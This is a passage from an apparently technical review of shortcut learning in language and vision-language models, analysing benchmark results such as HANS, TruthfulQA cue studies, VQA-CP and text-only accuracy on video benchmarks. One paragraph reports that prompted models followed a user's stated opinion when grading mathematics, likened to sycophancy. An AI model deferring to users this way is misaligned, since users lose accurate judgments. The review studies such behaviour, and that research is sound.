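| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 74.5 | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 | 59.7 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
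| LLaMA3-8B | 62.2 | 89.2 | 48.3 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

LLaMA3-70B had the largest drop in the paper's results, from 74.5% on ordinary MNLI to 11.1% on the grammatical-unit items, such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" followed by "The student waited". The paper's text instead highlights a 52.4-point drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo when the prompt included examples.

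These drops depend on the combination of model and shortcut more than on either alone. If we subtract each score in the table from the same model's score on ordinary MNLI and apply the two-way decomposition, the challenge set accounts for 33% of the variation and the model for 20%, leaving a remainder of 47%. For example, LLaMA2-13B collapsed on two of the HANS sets but lost nothing on the negation set, where GPT-4 lost 31 points. The calculation is rough because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so part of each drop on HANS reflects the change of task.

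The negation set also tests whether odd additions confuse a model, since a statement about green and red is out of place in a hypothesis. GPT-4 lost 18 points on the repetition set, which has no negation, so odd additions alone can confuse it. But Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B predicted contradiction more often when the negation was added, which suggests that they rely on the negation itself.

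Two smaller tests cover sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. Adding a statement with a negation lowered sentiment accuracy by 0.7 to 8.0 points. In paraphrase detection, the models scored 3.0 to 28.5 points lower on PAWS than on QQP, and the average drop was almost four times as large as for sentiment. Mistral-7B had the smallest paraphrase drop, but it scored only 52.6% on QQP, so its accuracy had little room to fall. PAWS is also harder than QQP, so comparing the two tasks overstates the difference in reliance on spurious correlations. These results are consistent with GPT-3's near-perfect attentiveness on PAWS, because noticing that two sentences are unrelated is much easier than noticing that two similar sentences differ in meaning.

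### Size, examples and step-by-step answers

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more when they answer directly. The evidence is clearest when the prompt includes three examples from MNLI. In that setting, LLaMA2 scored 75.3% with 7 billion parameters, 48.5% with 13 billion and 3.6% with 70 billion on the word-overlap items where the shortcut fails. Without examples, the pattern is less consistent. The 13-billion-parameter model was the worst of the three LLaMA2 models on two of the HANS sets, and the largest LLaMA3 did better than the smaller one on word overlap. GPT-4 was among the best models on all three HANS sets, so larger or stronger models do not always rely more on these shortcuts.

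The MNLI examples affected GPT-3.5-Turbo similarly to GPT-3 in the attentiveness test. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while its accuracy on the word-overlap items where the shortcut fails fell from 83.8% to 38.7%. When the examples came from the challenge sets instead, its accuracy on those items was 90.3%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo generally scored higher with examples from the challenge sets than with no examples. The researchers' figures therefore do not support their view that these examples still left the model worse off because of shortcuts learned in pre-training. On the grammatical-unit items, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.0% where the shortcut fails, but rose from 67.5% to 82.3% where it works. The average of the two halves was higher with the examples on all three HANS sets, as were the scores on the negation, repetition and style sets. The choice of examples therefore accounts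 for much of the harm that examples did to this model. The MNLI examples did not harm every model, since GPT-4 improved from 80.0% to 92.0% with them on the hardest of these sets.

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) seems to help a great deal. On the grammatical-unit items where the shortcut fails, it raised LLaMA2-13B from 0.8% to 41.7%, LLaMA3-70B from 11.1% to 71.6% and GPT-4 from 80.0% to 94.0%. The other half of the items shows how much of this is real improvement:

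| Model | Prompt | Shortcut works (%) | Shortcut fails (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | Direct answer | 95.9 | 0.8 | 48.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Step by step | 53.9 | 41.7 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Direct answer | 83.9 | 11.1 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Step by step | 48.5 | 71.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 96.7 | 80.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

LLaMA2-13B stopped answering "entailment" to nearly every item without getting better at telling the two kinds of item apart, much as BERT-base did with longer training. GPT-4 did get better at telling them apart, and LLaMA3-70B falls between LLaMA2-13B and GPT-4.

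Some of the remaining mistakes are visible in the models' written reasoning. Given the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", one model began by misreading it as saying that the doctors believed the managers made the introduction, and concluded that the managers had introduced the bankers. Yuan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Their stated confidence rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by more on the challenge sets than on ordinary MNLI.

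### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers now often test language models with multiple-choice questions. The partial-input baseline for these tests is the model's accuracy when given only the choices, without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) measured this in *Artifacts or Abduction* for four models on three datasets. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations, by up to 33 points.

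They found no evidence that memorisation alone explains this, which counts against contamination as a full explanation. Some choices are more likely to be correct regardless of the others, but this didn't fully explain the accuracy either, so the models probably also compared the choices. Sometimes they could infer the question from the choices. For example, a person who sees the choices Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice might guess that the question is "What is the capital of France?" This takes more than a superficial cue such as a negation word, but the model still hasn't answered the question in the test.

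A hypothesis-only model in NLI learns its cues from the dataset, whereas a prompted model that succeeds from the answer choices alone must use knowledge it learned before. Its accuracy therefore depends on the model's abilities as well as the answer choices, and a better model may score higher on the same data.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set of 820 questions, selected automatically from six commonsense datasets that models can often solve from the choices alone. The set can reveal whether a model relies too heavily on the choices, and none of the 12 models tested did so when given both the question and the choices. Srikanth and Rudinger reached the same conclusion for RoBERTa on SNLI. Models may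 differ more on other datasets, since these six share a format and a kind of reasoning.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models with and without reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking. Much longer reasoning did not significantly raise accuracy when models saw only the answer choices, even though it gave them more room to guess at the missing question. Training a model to reason with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, improved its accuracy on full questions more than its accuracy on choices alone. Both results suggest that reasoning mostly helps models use the question.

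Even so, the models' reasoning about full questions often contains strategies that also appear when they see only the choices. When GPT-5 read other models' reasoning from the choices alone, it could predict which answer they had picked but found no obvious signs of whether that answer was correct, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable way to detect a lucky guess.

### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

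Benchmarks vary widely in how much their answer choices reveal about which answer is correct. In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* measured this for 14 benchmarks with the same surface-feature classifier that had reached an AUC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA. The classifier's AUC was 0.641 on MNLI and 0.509, close to chance, on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On HaluEval QA, which contrasts accurate answers with made-up ones, it was 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

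The classifier uses only six features, and a stronger one can extract far more. According to *Judging by the Cover*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between TruthfulQA answers without the questions, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. A larger model might reach a similar score through factual knowledge, so surface cues do not account for all of the 83%.

These figures describe the data, so the researchers also tested whether models pick up the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer has the features that usually mark the true one in TruthfulQA. A second language model and then a person checked which answers were true. Without changing the nine language models they tested, the researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to separate true answers from false ones. They did this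 once with all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and once with the 476 left after they removed the most revealing pairs.

| Source of the representations | Trained on all pairs (%) | Trained on the cleaned pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 |
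| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 68.7 |

With chance at 50%, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B had clearly learned the surface cues. The same training data misled the classifier based on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 less. Cleaning the data raised accuracy by about 10 points on average. Random subsets of 476 pairs gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come from using less data. The choice of model made more difference than cleaning, since accuracy differed by 37 points between models trained on the same full set. On 131 other pairs, which a language model wrote and which were not designed to favor or oppose these cues, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine models.

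However, this experiment tested classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, and the unmodified language models they were built from might answer differently when prompted. The ranking of 14 models on the cleaned benchmark is better evidence about prompted use. Its rank correlation with the same models' ranking on the full benchmark was 0.915, near the low end of the range for random subsets of the same size.

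### Demographic cues and model families

Some recent tests use cues about people instead of cues in the wording. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict whether a person would believe a claim, given the person's gender, age, education or living area. Real people had judged the same claims. Demographic details can help with this prediction, so relying on them is not always a mistake.

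The researchers therefore selected claims that the demographic groups had judged alike, so the details were useless for predicting the judgments. They then replaced one detail with its opposite, such as "rural" with "urban", and counted how often the prediction changed. A change in this test is a sign that the model relies on a cue, whereas a change in CAT is a good sign because researchers there replace something that ought to matter.

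Mistral's predictions changed least often and Qwen's were also fairly stable, while those of the Llama and DeepSeek models changed much more often. Education and living area had the largest effects. The model families differed clearly on the same claims, but Borah and colleagues averaged the rates over their two datasets, so we can't compare the difference between families with the difference between datasets.

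Stability was also not associated with accuracy on the main task. On average across the claims in the larger dataset, Qwen2.5-14B predicted people's judgements correctly 96% of the time, Llama-3-8B 91% and Mistral-7B 70%. A model that makes little use of the description of the person will have a low rate of change whether or not it interprets the claim correctly. The researchers point out that a low rate does not guarantee fairness, because a model can also encode demographic effects indirectly.

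Further training almost removed the differences. Borah and colleagues first trained a small added component to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions about their beliefs, then froze it and trained a second component to predict reactions to claims. The rate of change fell to nearly zero, even for Llama, so a model family's reliance on demographic details when prompted is not a fixed property of its architecture.

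### Cancelling out a cue when the model is used

If a model's reliance comes from training that users can't see or repeat, they may still be able to reduce it through the way they query the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, proposed a method in October 2026 that edits the cue to each of its possible values, asks the model about every version, and averages the answers:

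f(x) = Σ w(s) × M(x with the cue set to s)

Here M is the probability that the model gives to a label, s is a value of the cue, and the weights w(s) add up to 1. The simplest version weights all values equally. The cue in the original text no longer affects the result, because the model answers the same set of edited texts whichever version the user started with.

Suppose a model has learned to tell attorneys from paralegals from short biographies, and that 95% of the paralegals in its training data but only 5% of the attorneys were women. Under the researchers' assumptions, the cue then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "attorney":

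λ(s) = log [ p(s | attorney) / p(s | paralegal) ]

This is log(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.9, for a woman and +2.9 for a man. A biography that fits both occupations equally well would get a 5% probability of "attorney" with female pronouns and 95% with male ones. Averaging the two gives 50%, whichever pronouns the biography originally used. Because the shift is the same for every biography, averaging with fixed weights also ranks the biographies in the same order as an ideal model that ignores gender, although the probabilities can be too high or too low.

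Matton and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families on this task and on grading solutions to mathematics problems. In the grading task, the cue is an added opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They arranged the test data so that the cue usually pointed to the wrong label. The figures are averages over the six models of the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

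| Model setting | Grading, original (AUROC) | Grading, averaged over edits (AUROC) | Occupation, original (AUROC) | Occupation, averaged over edits (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuned on labels with a misleading cue | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.378 | 0.945 |

Without any fine-tuning, the six models followed the stated opinion so closely that they usually ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one. Fine-tuning them on data where the opinion predicted the label made this only slightly worse, so the reliance must have come from their earlier training. It resembles sycophancy, the known tendency of language models to agree with users. On the occupation task, by contrast, gender lowered the same models' performance by only 0.03 when they were prompted, and they relied on it heavily only after fine-tuning on biased data.

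Whether an opinion counts as a spurious cue depends partly on the set-up. Someone who says that a solution is correct is often right, so taking the opinion into account isn't generally unreasonable. The test deliberately makes the opinion misleading, and the lower the AUROC, the more the opinion overrides the solution itself in the model's judgment.

The repaired scores for grading are still modest. An AUROC of 0.609 is not much better than chance, so with the opinion cancelled out, these models were poor at checking the mathematics. Rescaling a model's probabilities without changing the cue did not help at all in most cases, because rescaling every score in the same way leaves the order of the examples unchanged.

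The averages don't show whether the model families differ, but the method could. It measures a model's reliance on a cue by the average change in the model's log-odds when an edit changes that cue, and it needs no labelled data. Unlike CAT, it requires knowing the cue and its possible values in advance and using a second model to make the edits. The researchers used Claude Opus to edit the biographies. The six models they tested have at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

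## Vision-language reasoning

A model that answers questions about images can ignore the image, just as an NLI model can ignore the premise. It can still do well, because many kinds of question have one very common answer. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions, "white" to "what color is" and "yes" to "is the". An ordinary test set does not penalise this, because its common answers are the same as those in the training data.

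### Changing the common answers

To test for this shortcut, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the two versions of the VQA dataset into new versions called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If the "white" group is in the training set, the test questions with the same opening have other answers, such as "black".

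The procedure also chose groups so that nearly all the words and answers in the test set appear in the training set. A model therefore learns what "black" means from other kinds of question. The researchers did not try to change the kinds of image between the two sets. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

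They trained and tested six methods on the original datasets and again on the rearranged ones. The relative fall is the share of its accuracy that a method lost:

| Method (2017 or earlier) | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Relative fall, v2 (%) | Relative fall, v1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 | 73 | 76 |
| LSTM network, question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 63 | 58 |
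| LSTM network, question and image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 62 | 57 |
| SAN, which learns where to look in the image | 52.0 | 25.0 | 52 | 52 |
| NMN, which assembles a network to suit the question | 51.6 | 27.5 | 47 | 46 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 | 39 | 44 |

The five trained models scored between 34% and 41% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models must often have given the answer that was common in training.

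The relative fall depends more on the model than on the version of the dataset. On v2, it ranges from 39% to 62% among the four models that receive the image, while each trained model's fall differs by at most about 5 points between versions. But v2 is a rebalanced version of v1, so this comparison is weak evidence about datasets in general. Rebalancing only modestly lowered the question-only model's accuracy, from 48.2% to 43.0%.

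A large drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model makes little use of the image. SAN's accuracy fell 27.1 points from VQA v2 to VQA-CP v2, exactly as much as the question-only model's, so its lead over that model stayed at 9.0 points. The image helped SAN as much as before, and its accuracy fell because the common answers no longer helped. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 16.7 to 20.4 points, while the lead of the simple LSTM network that also takes the image as input shrank from 8.6 to 3.8.

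VQA-CP is also a severe test because its training set contains almost no counterexamples, whereas MNLI's contains a few hundred to the word-overlap shortcut. In VQA-CP, a question type and an answer that occur together in the test set never occur together in training. For example, a model has no evidence from training that "black" can answer a question that begins "what color is the".

A model's design can make up for some of this. Agrawal and colleagues rebuilt SAN so that the part that processes the image receives the question without its opening words. From what remains, such as "dog", it identifies features in the image, such as "black" and "furry". A separate part uses the whole question to predict the type of answer, such as a color. For yes/no questions, the model checks whether the image contains what the question mentions. With the same training data, the new model did significantly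 better than SAN on both versions of VQA-CP.

However, a model could do well on VQA-CP by avoiding this one shortcut while relying on others. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to VQA-CP v2 and introduces VQA-VS, a dataset with several test sets that each shift a different correlation. Methods designed against particular shortcuts did not do well across all of these test sets. The paper also criticises researchers who used VQA-CP v2's shifted test set to choose between versions of their model, since this tunes the model to the test.

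### Swapping the image or the question

VQA-CP requires a new model for each rearranged dataset. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT) instead examines a model trained in the usual way, by giving it a question with a random image or an image with a random question. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues applied it to two models, BLIP and ViLT, which they had fine-tuned on VQA 2.0 and NLVR2:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Predictions changed, image swapped (%) | Predictions changed, text swapped (%) |
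|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | BLIP | 77.5 | 65.1 | 89.6 |
| VQA 2.0 | ViLT | 70.3 | 63.6 | 89.3 |
| NLVR2 | BLIP | 81.1 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| NLVR2 | ViLT | 74.6 | 93.3 | 93.1 |

On VQA 2.0, BLIP changed its answer much more often when the question changed than when the image changed. Elazar and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of attention to the part that changed, so by their definition BLIP was more attentive to the text. Yet they cite these scores as an example of the models being more attentive to the images than to the text.

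Even a perfect model would show some of this difference. A random new question usually asks for another kind of answer, such as a number instead of a color, but an answer like "no" may still be right for a random new image. The researchers checked 25 swaps of each kind, and their results suggest that a perfect model would score about 84% on image swaps and 100% on question swaps. On image swaps, BLIP scores 19 points below that estimate and ViLT 20 points below. On question swaps, they score 10 and 11 points below.

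That suggests both models ignore the image more often than the question, but 25 examples are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the 84% is about 65% to 94%, and BLIP's 65.1% is at the bottom of that range. The pairs of similar images in VQA 2.0 would allow a stricter test, because a model that detects only the general subject of an image would probably change its answer when given a random image but not when given the similar one.

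The results for text cues are consistent with the difference between VQA 2.0 and NLVR2. BLIP trained only on the questions answered 40.0% of VQA 2.0 correctly, compared with 24.2% for the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. (ViLT's figure is 50.7% in the results table but 42.1% in the prose.) Models trained only on the images scored close to the majority baseline. On NLVR2, neither the text nor the images were enough alone. The text-only models scored 42.2% and 49.3% on a task with two possible answers.

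For image swaps, scores differ by about 30 points between the two datasets and by less than 3 between the two models. In the two-way decomposition, the dataset accounts for over 99% of the variation, but this share comes from only four scores. The datasets also have different kinds of answer. On NLVR2, CAT examines only predictions of "true", and a random pair of photographs almost always makes a statement false, so the highest possible score is close to 100%.

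### What newer models can answer without the image

Studies of current models mostly report text-only accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when it receives only the question and any answer options. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2026) measured it for seven models on three video benchmarks. VideoMME covers videos of all kinds, while VideoMMMU and MMVU require expert or college-level knowledge. The models received neither the videos nor their subtitles.

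| Model | VideoMME (%) | VideoMMMU (%) | MMVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

From such scores, Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40–60% of the questions can be answered from text alone. That includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at the chance rate c, then

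accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, k is (58.2 − 25.0) / 75.0, or 44%. Across the table, k ranges from 27% to 57%. These values are still high for benchmarks of video understanding, especially since VideoMME's creators had tried to remove questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video.

Zhang and colleagues describe four ways models can answer questions about a video without using the video. First, the wording can reveal the answer, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it and one option is that it becomes more colorful. Second, models can use world knowledge, such as the fact that people usually descend cliffs on a rope. Third, they can eliminate unlikely options, such as pouring cooking oil into the sink or onto the floor when a wok is another option. Fourth, they can guess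 what a typical video would show, such as a cat grooming itself, and happen to be right. World knowledge is the most common of the four on VideoMMMU and MMVU.

High text-only accuracy is partly a sign of a capable model. Among four models that the researchers tested with and without the video, larger or newer versions did better on the text alone, but the accuracy gained from adding the video often stayed the same or fell.

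The spread between models is also larger here than in the attentiveness scores. On a single benchmark, the best and worst of the seven models are 13 to 23 points apart, while the average scores on the three benchmarks are only 10 points apart. In the two-way decomposition, the model accounts for 59% of the variation and the benchmark for 31%. But if we first subtract the chance level from each score, the model and the benchmark account for 46% each.

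*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 44.8% on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations in images, when given only the text. This is similar to its text-only accuracy on VideoMME and MMVU, but it is only 3 points above the 41.8% expected from guessing on CV-Bench. On VideoMMMU, its text-only accuracy was lower but 28.8 points above guessing.

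Text-only accuracy is also high on two older image benchmarks. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models from different companies the questions without the images, eight times each. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions. Guessing among AI2D's four options would give 25%, so by the formula above, the models would know about 56% of the answers. Brown and colleagues report 52.3% for GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set, which is close to the average of the five newer models.

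### What text-only accuracy does not show

As with multiple-choice questions in text, a model that can answer without part of the input may still use that part when it is available. For example, a model asked "What color is the fire engine?" without the picture might answer "red", which is probably right and would count towards its text-only accuracy. If the same model answers "yellow" when shown a yellow fire engine, it has not relied on the usual color. Detecting this requires a test that changes the image.

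Low text-only accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model trained with images may perform worse without one. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on exam questions from MMLU and ARC, which need no image. Vicuna got 53.9% right, while LLaVA got only 39.8% and was far more overconfident. If LLaVA did equally badly on the text of questions from a vision-language benchmark, its text-only accuracy would understate how many of them can be answered without the image.

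Kim and colleagues also replaced the images instead of just removing them. They took 4,500 questions from the first version of VQA and had one model describe each image. An image generator then made a new image from each description.

| What LLaVA received with the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 88.3 |
| Description of the image | 72.3 |
| New image drawn from the description | 84.4 |

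The new picture, generated from the description alone, recovered 12 of the 16 points that LLaVA had lost, so details missing from the description cannot explain most of the loss. LLaVA used the information better as an image than as text. The image generator may have added typical details that happened to be correct, such as the usual color of a fire engine, so the experiment does not completely separate the effects of form and content. It also covers only one fairly old model.

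### Training on the test set

Text-only accuracy can also miss cues because a prompted model can use what it already knows but has not had a chance to learn the patterns of a particular benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that designers should train a text-only model on their own test set before releasing the benchmark. The researchers split the questions into five parts, fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so the model is always scored on questions it was not trained on.

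This partial-input baseline does not need a separate training set, which many current benchmarks lack. It also gives a score for each question, so a designer can rewrite or remove the questions on which a text-only model scores highest. The scores below are the average probability that Qwen2-7B gives to the right option or, for questions with numerical answers, a measure of how close its answer is to the correct one. GPT-4o's figures are accuracies, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

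| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | GPT-4o without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, number questions | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

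The two methods give different results. GPT-4o did best on MMMU, where Qwen2-7B learned nothing by this measure, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes from pre-training knowledge. GPT-4o did worst on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, where Qwen2-7B learned a lot. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, which had been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the images. A text-only test without training would have rated the two benchmarks alike, although VSI-Bench contains much stronger patterns.

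Those patterns come from the templates that generated the questions. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", so a model can get most of them right by always answering "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is never the correct answer in the 42 that mention one.

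A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test set. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video (20.4 points) and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it (18.8 points). The model could therefore have got nearly all of the improvement from the text alone. This doesn't prove that it ignores the video when it has one, because it might have learned some of the same answers from the videos too.

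The effect of model size also depends on the benchmark. Across three sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision, using a larger language model raised text-only scores on MMMU by more than adding images improved performance. On VSI-Bench, text-only scores stayed flat, and the improvement came from vision. This is consistent with the difference between knowledge and answer patterns, because a larger model has learned more facts, but its size would not help it predict that the answer is usually "2".

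### Benchmarks built to remove text cues

Brown and colleagues also tested whether removing the most predictable questions makes vision matter more. They wrote filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench and removed 54% of the questions. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B then scored 48.7 with the video and 32.0 without it, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the smaller test does not explain the increase. For Cambrian-S, a spatial reasoning model, the filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points.

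These two models had the highest text-only scores on the original benchmark. The gap did not grow much for the others, and for LLaVA-OneVision-7B it shrank by half a point. The filtering therefore mattered most for models that could answer more of the original questions from text alone. It also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

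MMGist applies a filter of this kind to 18 benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that their five models answered correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. That eliminated 41% of the 23,250 questions. They then removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, and finally those with faulty answers or unclear wording. After all three steps, they kept 15.7% of MMMU and 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual puzzles.

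The filtering barely changed how the models ranked. The scores of 27 models on MMGist and on the original questions had a rank correlation of 0.98, although the average score was 20.3% lower on MMGist. Text cues can therefore inflate scores without making a worse model score higher than a better one. The 20.3% drop does not measure that inflation, because the later filters also removed easy questions.

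*MMGist* selects from existing questions, but *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the images and changes the questions. It took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini rewrote the original question for one version and used smaller questions about the image's details for two others. For the hardest version, Gemini was given only the image, so the new question could not carry over any wording from the original.

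Six open models scored between 1% and 9% without the images. On the original questions, they scored 5–9% without the images and 40–69% with them. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions cannot be answered from the text alone. But some of the original questions come from AI2D, where Yuan and colleagues found a text-only accuracy of 66.7%. The two studies used different models and only some of the same questions, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

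The answer format probably explains more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so models that score below 10% either had no options or often declined to answer. Another language model graded the answers, and it would presumably mark "I cannot see an image" as wrong. Separating a lack of cues from a refusal to guess would require telling the models to guess and counting how often they declined.

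With the images, accuracy on the hardest version ranged from 10.0% to 42.0%. Singla and colleagues write that open models fell to 10–16% while proprietary ones stayed at 27–38%, but in their results the open model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest score of all eleven models. The drop from the original questions is weak evidence that models rely on text, since the new questions are harder in other ways. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for this version.

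Cues can also reveal whether a question is answerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined four benchmarks that mix questions that can be answered from the image with questions that can't. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the text and trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations to distinguish the two kinds. They then did the same with only the images.

| Benchmark | Text-only classifier (%) | Image-only classifier (%) |
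|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| TUBench | 68.7 | 60.9 |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| VAD-R | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Given only the text, the same model and method gave results 42 points apart on different data, so the data made a large difference in this comparison. In one part of TUBench, the image alone was enough for over 99% accuracy, because its makers had created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells.

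Half of the questions in VAD-R, He and Chen's own benchmark, are answerable, so its scores are at chance. This is partly by design, because He and Chen selected the questions with a text-only classifier based on the same model. Another model might still detect cues that this one did not.

On VAD-R, whether models took missing evidence into account depended heavily on how they were asked. When asked simply to answer the questions, eight open models declined only 11.4% of those that could not be answered from the image. When asked whether each question could be answered, they identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. For three closed models, the rate rose from 16.3% to 94.9%. The models could often tell that the image was not enough, but they usually answered anyway. Even a benchmark without text cues can therefore give very different results for the same model and images, depending on how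 the questions are asked.

Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to choose training data. In a large set of image and video questions, GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% without the image or video. They removed those questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest with reinforcement learning, which gave results up to 6.2 points better than training on the full set. In the test with 16 frames per video, this training raised average accuracy on the three video benchmarks from 54.6% to 56.8%, and accuracy on the questions that require the video from 42.9% to 45.2%. If the training had mainly taught the model to rely less on text, we would expect the second gain to be clearly larger, but the two are almost the same. The remaining training questions were also harder, which may itself have improved the results.
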